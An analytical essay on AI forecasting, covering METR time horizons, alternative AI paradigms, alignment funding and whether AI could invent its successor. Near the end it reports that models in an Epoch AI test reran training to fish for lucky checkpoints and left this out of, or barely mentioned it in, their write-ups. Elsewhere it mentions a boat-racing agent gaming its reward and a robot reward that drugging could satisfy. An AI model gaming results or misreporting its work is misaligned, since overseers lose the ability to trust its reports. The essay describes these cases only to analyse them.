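METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. As it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form:

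chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the system succeeds on 50 per cent of tasks. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little more than threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models have reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

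The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, such as those from tasks that no person finished. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for a 27-hour model could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR's earlier tasks were too easy to measure the best models of early 2026 well. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

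Scores on other tests are rising too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the organisation ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent.

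These systems are all large neural networks trained by gradient descent and built around language models. If deep learning had been close to its limit in 2024, progress should have slowed, but it sped up. This is good evidence against an early limit but not against a later one. METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowdown, and says that any estimate of where an S-curve would flatten depends heavily on small differences in the data.

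The tests also favour the kind of work that current training methods suit best. Reinforcement learning requires a way to check whether an attempt succeeded, which is easy for a program or a proof but hard for, say, the choice of a research topic. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. Its November update added some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

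Ordinary work inside AI companies falls somewhere between. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate AI's horizon on real work, meaning the length of task it can complete 80 per cent of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

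OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. In October the rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

How much these gaps matter depends on how far AI still has to go. One rough milestone on the way to transformative AI is a task that would take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. A horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent success has to double about six times to get there, which takes just under two years at the recent rate and about three and a half at the old one. Naam's horizon of 16 minutes, at 80 per cent success, has to double about 13 times, which takes roughly four years or seven and a half. Even these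 longer estimates are too short if real work improves more slowly than benchmarks. Still, if growth stays exponential, a hundredfold disagreement about current ability changes the forecast by only a few years. It matters much more if the shortfall on messy tasks is a sign that reinforcement learning can't teach judgement.

In that case people might need a new idea, because nobody has an automatic way to reward good judgement. The resulting system would probably still be a neural network, since nothing in these results suggests that networks are incapable of good judgement.

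### Whether reasoning models were a new idea

The version of the premise in which no new ideas are needed is the hardest to assess because people disagree about what counts as a new idea. Reasoning models are a good test case because they are the biggest change since 2022 in how developers build leading systems.

In 2022, developers usually trained a large transformer to predict the next word in a great deal of text, then adjusted it with human feedback so that it gave helpful answers. These models began answering immediately. To make a reasoning model, developers start with a network like this and give it problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before each answer, and when the answer is right, gradient descent makes those steps more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at breaking problems down and finding its own mistakes. Users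 can then let it write out more steps for harder questions.

Researchers already had most of the ingredients. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and by 2022 people knew that language models did better at arithmetic if they wrote out their working. Developers then combined the two on a very large scale, and it worked.

Understanding AI gives time horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and three hours for GPT-5. The tenfold jump from GPT-4 to o1 is less of a breakthrough than it looks, because the two releases were 21 months apart. The horizon therefore doubled about every six months, only slightly faster than the trend since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going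 from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that two-to-30-minute range, so it was easier than its size suggests.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Companies did scale it up, and the horizon grew faster that year, doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, but there were no very large jumps. Reinforcement learning therefore looks more like another ingredient that responds to scale than a discovery that changed everything at once.

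Suppose, then, that a direct descendant of o1 becomes the first transformative AI. Whether the premise came true depends on how somebody had stated it in 2022:

| Statement of the premise in 2022 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same recipe with a bigger network and more text | False | Much of the gain came from a different kind of training |
| A language model much like today's | Disputed | It has the same basic architecture, but it learns and answers differently |
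| No new understanding of how intelligence works | True | Developers combined known methods and found that they worked |
| No insight as large as deep learning itself | True | Reinforcement learning on top of a language model is a smaller step |
| A large neural network trained by gradient descent | True | Nothing about this changed |

Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI is the third of these. It is easy to meet, because engineers can change almost everything about a system without understanding intelligence any better. The first is so strict that it had already failed by the end of 2024, so a funder who means the first by "scaling" is relying on a false forecast. Its failure doesn't affect a funder who means the third.

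Two people who agree on what a new idea is can still disagree about whether a particular advance was one. One might count reasoning models because they showed something deep, that a system can learn to think by practising on problems with answers. The other might reply that researchers had suspected this for years and only needed language models good enough to try it. Forecasters would help by saying in advance what would count. For example, a forecaster could say now that a memory that keeps a record of every working day will count as a new idea if it depends on a new theory of why old knowledge survives new learning, but not if engineers build it by adjusting existing methods.

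A long-running agent is a model inside ordinary software that lets it use tools, keep notes and check its work, often for hours. That software isn't trained by gradient descent, but it can make a large difference to what the model achieves. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. It still makes sense to call such an agent deep learning, because it could do nothing without the network. But an alignment theory that covers only the network might miss what happens when a thousand copies leave notes for each other.

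### Gains from computing power and gains from methods

The language-model version of the assumption would look strong if bigger training runs explained nearly all recent progress, since companies could keep building data centres. But if better methods explain much of that progress, further progress depends on people continuing to find them.

After an 11-week study inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate measures progress on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research.

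METR's finding is about the acceleration, not progress as a whole, so it is compatible with a large role for computing power. In an invented example, a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year, six from more computing power and four from better methods. If it now rises by 19 and computing power still contributes six, better methods contribute 13. They account for all of the acceleration, but the score would rise by six fewer points a year if the company stopped scaling.

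Outsiders also can't check the finding properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam mentions a separate analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend much more on experiments and staff without scaling up its final training runs any faster than before.

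Together they make it unlikely that recent progress came from size alone. We can't tell from them whether the better methods included a qualitatively new idea, because this kind of accounting measures how much a change helped, not what sort of change it was. A hundred tweaks that each improve efficiency by 2.3 per cent add up to about the same tenfold gain as one large discovery, but only the discovery could refute the no-new-ideas version.

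METR's steady trend since 2019 is weak evidence that progress has come from many small tweaks rather than one great discovery. Many small tweaks would produce a smooth curve much like METR's, whereas one great discovery should produce a visible jump. The evidence is weak because a discovery can also spread gradually, as companies learn to use it and spend more on it.

### How the three versions compare

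The premise is about which kind of AI becomes transformative first, so it depends on speed as well as on what each kind could eventually do. A simple model includes both:

P(premise) = c × (1 − r)^T

Here c is the chance that the kind of system in question can become transformative at all, T is the number of years that would take, and r is the chance in any one year that somebody builds transformative AI some other way first. Suppose that for neural networks c is 90 per cent and r is 2 per cent. The neural-network version of the assumption then has an 85 per cent chance of being true if T is three years and a 66 per cent chance if T is 15. For language models much like today's, c should be lower, and r should be higher because the rivals also include every other sort of neural network. If c is 70 per cent and r is 8 per cent, the language-model version has a 55 per cent chance of being true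 if T is three years and a 20 per cent chance if T is 15.

Nobody has measured these inputs, so the results are not estimates, but they show why the versions' probabilities differ more the later transformative AI arrives. If today's methods are about to produce transformative AI, there is hardly time for anyone to replace the transformer, let alone gradient descent. Rapid progress therefore makes every version more likely, especially the language-model version, even if we don't know the limits of deep learning. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s should be much less confident in the language-model version.

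The evidence best supports the neural-network version of the assumption. This version would still hold if advanced AI came from reasoning models, agents or most of the new architectures that people might try. The Metaculus forecasters favoured it heavily, and a respondent to the AAAI survey could accept it without changing any answers. It would be false only if somebody built a different kind of system that caught up with deep learning, which is improving faster than ever. Some researchers expect this, for reasons that benchmark scores don't address.

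The no-new-ideas version is the next most likely, if a new idea means a new understanding of how intelligence works. Known methods have taken AI from four-minute tasks to 27-hour ones in under four years. But most AAAI respondents doubted that such methods would be enough for AGI, and they may turn out to be right about judgement and messy work, where results have been weak. Someone who counts smaller advances as new ideas should be less confident in this version, and could reasonably say that it has already failed once.

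The language-model version can't be more likely than either of the others, because it implies both. It will probably hold for the next two or three years, since all the leading systems are language models. But it also has the most ways to fail. A successor to the transformer, training mainly on video or physical experience, or a network that keeps learning while in use might each be enough to make it false. Open Philanthropy's 2025 rule comes closest to relying on this version, and no survey or forecast here gives a probability for it.

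## Which other paths do researchers expect, and who funds alignment work for them?

Researchers who think language models won't be enough disagree about what will replace them. Most of the well-funded ones still plan to use neural networks, so even if they are right about language models, the assumption that advanced AI will use neural networks would still hold. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is also unsure that current methods are enough. He sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas", according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer.

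Investors have put billions of dollars into building these alternatives, but hardly anyone funds research on how to align them. Funders who support theory with no link to deep learning usually give reasons other than aligning these alternatives.

### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects someone to discover how the human brain learns and build an AI that learns the same way. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, centred on the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering system, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies rewards, so that pain feels bad and food feels good to a hungry person. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* traces all human desires, even compassion and the wish for justice, to those rewards.

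A brain-like AGI would use its model of the world to predict where different plans would lead, and choose the plans it had learned to value. Byrnes considers this a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. He thinks aligning it has more in common with aligning the programs that learned to play Go in the 2010s than with aligning language models.

Byrnes's main argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is that the algorithm already exists in people's heads. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets with that one design. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. He guesses that an AI with this core could train to human level on something like one consumer graphics card, and that researchers might need 30 person-years or less to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence.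 He thinks this is probably five to 25 years away. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence.

The brain shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, but not that anyone will find it before neural networks have transformed the world, and the premise is about which comes first. Byrnes avoids this objection because he also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he states that belief in the essay without defending it. Even if brain-like AGI came first, it might not refute the neural-network version of the premise, since the new algorithm could train a large network by gradient descent.

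Critics object that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes answered in 2025 by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize, even though the proof might be simple. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. The long wait fits his point that an insight can stay hidden for a long time, but AI's role in the proof is awkward for what he told Liron early in 2026. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he said that language models struggle more the further they get into territory no person has explored.

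In the same interview he admitted that the power of language models would probably have surprised him, and he withdrew his older prediction that they would plateau. He said that chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He still expects language models to remain weaker than the brain in some respects. This prediction is much harder to test than the old one, because it is compatible with any improvement in mathematics or programming. In 2025 he gave a more useful test, which is whether language models can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help.

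His more specific criticism is that a language model's weights stop changing when its training ends. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March 2026, he argues that imitating people can't teach a system to keep learning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that continual learning may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

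Both sides could be right. Byrnes leaves open whether developers could add a procedure that collects new data and keeps adjusting the weights, but the learning would then come from that procedure rather than from imitation. *My research agenda and work* treats a language model with such additions as the most likely route to AI that could take over the world, though it allows that Byrnes's path might overtake it. The language model with these additions would still be a large neural network trained by gradient descent.

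### How reward would shape a brain-like AI's motives

Byrnes mainly studies what the steering system of a brain-like AI should reward. In a very simplified version, the AI keeps an estimate of how good each kind of event is and corrects it whenever that event happens:

new value = old value + step size × (reward − old value)

Suppose programmers give a household robot a reward of 1 whenever its owner smiles, and the step size is 0.5. The robot starts out indifferent to smiles. After one smile it values them at 0.5, after two at 0.75 and after three at 0.875. It then searches its model of the world for plans that lead to smiles, such as telling a joke or drugging the owner, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. If the reward were always zero, the robot would never come to prefer anything. Byrnes argues that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would likewise act at random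 forever with a reward of zero, and wouldn't start fighting for justice.

When a system learns the wrong thing today, programmers switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this approach to fail catastrophically as systems approach and pass human ability. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he imagines future developers who have a slot in their code labelled "reward function" and don't know what to put in it. He wants them to be able to look up a good answer.

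Byrnes has two rough plans, though he thinks both have severe problems that may have no solution. One is to build something like human social instincts into the reward, since at least a few people turn out wise and kind. But those instincts may work well only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives in a society where no one is too powerful. The other plan is to give the system good desires at some point and then largely stop correcting them. Such a system would be less likely to pursue a flawed reward to extremes, but its desires might drift as it learned new things and found new options.

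This research would matter much less for a language model, which learns most of its behaviour from human text, but it would still have some use because developers also reward language models for correct answers. Conversely, a study of which documents make a chatbot honest is of little use to the developers of a system that doesn't learn by imitating documents. Those developers might also have no written reasoning to monitor. And if one graphics card is enough for training, governments can't control the technology by watching giant data centres.

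### World models and learning by trial and error

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 and started AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion in seed funding, according to the Financial Express article *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company is developing world models, systems that learn how the world works from video and other observations.

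Instead of predicting the next word or the pixels of a video, LeCun's design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), predicts a summary. One network turns a scene into a list of numbers, another predicts the list for what comes next, and training reduces the error:

error = distance between the predicted summary and the actual summary

A video of a falling glass contains millions of details, such as the flicker of light on the table. A good summary leaves those out and keeps the fact that the glass is about to break. Engineers have to stop the network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make the prediction error zero and teach it nothing. An agent with a good world model could simulate actions before taking them. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it hadn't seen before.

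People who favour this approach point out that humans need little experience to learn to drive. A teenager in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised driving. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still make odd mistakes. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about driving but can't drive.

One reply is that a network may have to model the world to predict text well. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on move lists from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. But other researchers trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly and found that their internal maps were full of impossible routes, Transformer reports. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence of a good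 world model.

LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026) introduces the lecture he gave at a computer vision conference that September with the claim that AI can never master the physical world through language alone.

Results since 2025 have mostly favoured LeCun's opponents, because language models have become much better at long tasks. World models are at an earlier stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares them to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle that support JEPA's choice of what to predict but also show that current models are brittle. LeCun's case is stronger for physical work, which the main tests of language models don't cover.

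David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to train AI without any human data. He has raised over $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. His earlier program AlphaZero beat a leading chess engine without studying any human games. But success is much harder to define for an AI that runs a hospital than in chess, where there is a clear winner.

If LeCun or Silver succeeds, the language-model version of the premise will be false, but the neural-network version will probably be true, since both rely on large neural networks. People would disagree about the no-new-ideas version. One could argue that AMI Labs is scaling up a known method, since LeCun introduced JEPA in 2022, or that JEPA's approach of learning to predict summaries is the kind of new idea the field was missing.

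Both kinds of system would need some measure of which outcomes are good, so Byrnes's research on rewards would be useful for both. OpenAI once trained agents to race boats in a video game, but the agents learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, shares Forethought's view that training on human writing may make models easier to align, and told Transformer that people may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising such models first. A theory of how chatbots absorb human values would be useless for Silver's systems, but a theory of which solutions gradient descent tends to find could apply to all of these networks, as could many methods for looking inside them.

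### Hybrids of neural networks and rules

In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Some companies now want to combine explicit rules and concepts with neural networks. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a very dense net that will always have some small holes. He thinks that people come up with new ideas by continually revising a web of concepts, and that a language model can't do this because its weights are fixed. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore joins a language model to a system that works with explicit concepts. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026.

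In an early demonstration, an engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. It suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it designed something similar. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so the demonstration is poor evidence that hybrids can invent things that language models can't. AI's recent mathematical proofs also weaken Cao's argument, though proving an old conjecture doesn't necessarily require a new concept.

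Alignment researchers could prove properties of the rule-following part of a hybrid system. For example, a hospital might get a proof that its system never prescribes penicillin to a patient whose record lists an allergy. Nobody can yet prove anything similar about the weights of a large language model. But the proof wouldn't protect the patient if the neural part of the hybrid misread the record. Researchers would need interpretability methods for that part, and they couldn't use those methods to check whether the rules were right.

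Whether a hybrid system counts as scaled-up deep learning depends on how much of its capability comes from the neural network. If the rules only check a language model's output, the neural-network version of the premise is still a fair description of the system.

### Hardware that current tools can't read

Many interpretability methods treat the state of a network as a list of numbers, h. A probe looks for some property, such as whether the network represents a statement as false, by computing a weighted sum:

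score = w · h + b

To steer the network, researchers add a multiple of some direction v to the same list:

new h = h + a × v

Both methods require researchers to read the list, and steering also requires them to change it. This is easy on graphics chips, which process such lists step by step, but it might be impossible on some neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's circuits.

Shallow Review's *Theory*, a catalogue of alignment research, describes an agenda meant for this case, called High-Actuation Spaces. Its proponents want to infer a system's goals from a diagram that leaves out the hardware. They hope to use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to guarantee that the diagram is accurate. The catalogue lists seven papers for the agenda.

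Their argument is only that probes and steering won't transfer if later AI runs on different hardware. It doesn't give a reason to expect such hardware, and it isn't a forecast that recent results could have confirmed or refuted. The hardware is also separate from how the system learns. Engineers might train a network on graphics chips and then run it on a neuromorphic one. The neural-network version of the premise would still be true, and researchers could study the original copy with their usual tools. But they would have a serious problem if the chip kept learning and changed in ways that nobody could copy.

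A method for inferring goals that doesn't depend on a system's hardware should in principle work on language models too, so this agenda would still have some use if advanced AI is scaled-up deep learning. For language models, though, it would compete with probes, which researchers already know how to use.

### Who pays for theory with no link to deep learning

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 until 2026, explained its decisions in unusual detail. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) describes a grant to Alex Flint for independent research on optimisation, knowledge and agency. Oliver Habryka thought Flint was very good at exposing hidden assumptions in how alignment researchers state their problems. He also worried that researchers would swap the hard problems for easier ones, which bring quicker progress and more prestige. His worry is a reason to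 be wary of requiring alignment theory to apply to deep learning, because that requirement encourages theorists to choose problems they can study in today's networks. But Habryka didn't mention that advanced AI might not be deep learning.

An earlier report, the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), covers three more grants for theory:

- John Wentworth was testing whether trained systems naturally come to use the same concepts as people. This work had a clear link to neural networks, and four of the six fund managers gave it the highest possible score.
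- Adam Shimi wanted to define precisely what it means for a system to have goals. Adam Gleave, who wrote up the grant, hoped this would reduce confusion in the field.
- David Reber planned to build and extend a mathematical model of a cautious agent. Evan Hubinger suspected that the model's guarantees would break down for deep learning, because developers can't fully control what kind of agent their training produces.

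Hubinger supported Reber's grant anyway, because the sum was small and Reber would learn a lot and would be working with Michael Cohen, who had a strong record. Hubinger thought good researchers should have a kind of tenure that lets them pursue ideas their funders doubt. He also hoped the theory would eventually help people train safer agents. He could therefore fund theory that probably wouldn't apply to deep learning as it stood without expecting a different kind of AI.

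Ryan Kidd, who works at the research training programme MATS, came closer to funding research as insurance. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains his 2024 grant to an organisation that helps academics from other fields work on AI safety. Kidd thought its basic research was unlikely to succeed but might be critical in some bad scenarios, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or the failure of plans to have early AI systems do alignment research. He thought it might also matter if AGI took longer than he expected. Only this last case is closely related to the assumption that advanced AI will be scaled-up deep learning, because a delay gives other kinds of AI more time to arrive first.

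Kidd also argued that such research was neglected, since the large funders had been moving towards applied work. But he acknowledged that PIBBSS had a large budget and would probably have managed without his money. He also said he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research himself. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, replied that current deep learning systems are only stand-ins for the AI that people worry about, and that researchers who forget this make characteristic mistakes. He still favoured quick experiments on current systems.

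| Grant or programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund to Reber | $3,273 |
| Kidd to PIBBSS | $25,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund to Wentworth | $35,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund to Shimi | $60,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund to Flint | $80,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund to David Krueger's deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge | $200,000, with up to $120,000 expected back |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for work on deep learning | $16.6 million |
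| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | Up to $160 million |

The Long-Term Future Fund's four theory grants total about $178,000. That is 7 per cent of what the fund gave in those two rounds, and 1 per cent of what Open Philanthropy paid out through its call for work on deep learning. The comparison is rough, because some other grants were partly theoretical and Wentworth's could be classified either way.

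Byrnes is the clearest case of a researcher funded to prepare for one particular non-prosaic path, brain-like AGI. Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute have funded him since August 2022, though he doesn't say how much. He thinks that preparing for brain-like AGI gets "by far" even fewer people and less money than preparing for dangerous language models.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported some of this work indirectly. In 2021 the investor Jaan Tallinn gave $675,000 through it to the Long-Term Future Fund, equal to more than two thirds of the July round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money using the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. An unusual theorist may therefore need to persuade only one evaluator whom a funder trusts, instead of a whole committee. Funders who want the same project split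 the cost in proportion to their total giving.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 after giving away just under $35 million in nine years, less than a quarter of the grant to Resolution. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers considered their other work more valuable, and other organisations had begun to make similar grants. Some of the most promising grants had also created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is for existing applicants and similar projects. Much of that will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-Process and expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

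The other $0.9 million went to the new Transformative AI Fund. Theorists can apply there at any time without an introduction, but the fund has a new team and no record of supporting work like Flint's. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can decided that it couldn't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one.

### Paying for a safer kind of AI

Some funders support a different kind of AI because they think it would be safer, much as MIRI hoped in 2016 to steer the field towards designs that people could align. They only have to think that their money might change what people build, even if they don't expect that kind of AI to come first without their help.

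Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, is of this kind. It aims for AI systems whose safety people can check mathematically against an explicit model of the world. According to a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, stopped leading it in 2024 to work on the programme. The UK AI Security Institute's grant to LawZero for its low-agency system has a similar purpose. Both approaches can use neural networks, so a funder can support them and still expect advanced AI to be built with deep learning.

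*Position Paper* (2025) recommends a path closer to the one Byrnes expects: making AGI agents more like animals in their drives and in how they process information, and teaching them ethical principles from the start. It argues that people and trained animals show that this kind of mind can be aligned well enough. Byrnes studies brain-like AGI because he sees it as a danger, and compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety and doesn't want an earthquake. Marblestone also thinks that AI based on neuroscience might be quite dangerous.

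A funder who pays for a safer alternative could therefore make things worse. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful presents the work as good for safety, for example as more controllable or more robust. He believes they are sincere but mistaken. Such researchers don't depend on charitable funders. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence alone have raised more than $2 billion, about six times what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

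## Could deep learning systems invent the kind of AI that replaces them?

The premise covers only the first transformative AI, so even if it is true, a funder who relies on it could still be wrong about what comes next. Suppose a company's neural networks become good enough at AI research to discover a way to build AI that works better than training neural networks. The company switches to it, and within a year the world's most powerful systems are of a kind that no funded theory describes. Current models seem far from doing this. They are good at improving existing methods, but in the most direct test so far they couldn't match one recent human invention.

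### How the premise could be true and soon stop mattering

The argument has four steps:

1. The first transformative AI is scaled-up deep learning.
2. It takes over much of AI research.
3. It finds a different and better way to build AI, and developers adopt it.
4. The new systems are the most capable, so they most need aligning, and theory about neural networks doesn't describe them.

Many people accept step 2. Forecasts of explosive AI progress often depend on it, and leading AI companies openly plan for it, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Open Philanthropy wanted more principled theory in 2025 partly because human-level AI could do AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that automating this research could make it harder for people to understand or control what happens next, while giving companies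 a strong incentive to remove people from the process.

None of this requires step 3. Progress could be just as explosive if AIs doing research only built better neural networks, and Open Philanthropy doesn't claim in its call that they would build anything else. Step 3 is still worth taking seriously, partly because Steven Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI might need only 30 person-years of work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. Ten thousand AIs doing research at human speed could do that much work in about a day if it could be divided evenly among them. But they would have to explore ideas that no person has explored, and Byrnes expects language models to struggle with that.

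Others doubt step 2, at least for now. Some core members of Kirgis's team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon.

Step 4 can also mislead, because neural networks would be designing the new systems, and people can't trust the designs if they can't trust the networks. Theory that helps to align neural networks would therefore still matter a great deal, even if it didn't apply to the systems those networks built.

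A funder can add this scenario to the earlier calculation for choosing between two proposals. Suppose the funder is 90 per cent confident in the premise, but thinks that if the premise is true, there is a 30 per cent chance that a different kind of AI soon replaces deep learning. The chance that the systems most in need of alignment are neural networks is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Suppose also that alignment work matters equally whether or not those systems are neural networks, and that theory with no link to deep learning would do twice as much good if they are not as linked theory would if they are. The funder should then prefer the linked proposal only if the chance that they are neural networks is above 67 per cent. At 63 per cent it should prefer the unlinked proposal, though it would have chosen the linked one, at 90 per cent, if it had considered only the first transformative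 AI.

But if AI could do half of the new theory once people needed it, the early human work would be worth only half as much in the takeover scenario. The linked proposal would then again be the better one, 0.63 to 0.47. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the scenario's importance for funding depends both on whether AI can invent its replacement and on how much of the alignment theory it could supply.

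### Whether current models can invent methods

Epoch AI tested invention directly in October 2026. As Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it chose a training technique that people had published too recently for the models to have seen. The technique, called SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, cut off their internet access and asked them to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared their gains with SDPO's:

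share of gain = (new method's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain over the baseline, apparently by copying older methods. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, that would be a score of 51.5. A generous estimate is 35 per cent, but the lower figure accounts for the fact that Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

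Both models reran nearly identical training when they got stuck, and benefited from lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted Sol's reruns. People had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

Fable 5's score may understate what its developer can do in private, because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Newer models have also come out since Epoch AI designed the test. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but even they didn't fully match it, so the models have trouble carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them. But SDPO is only a new way to train a neural network. Inventing a replacement for neural networks would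 presumably be much harder, so failure at the easier task is fairly strong evidence that these models couldn't do it with similar resources. It is weaker evidence about what thousands of better models could do in a year.

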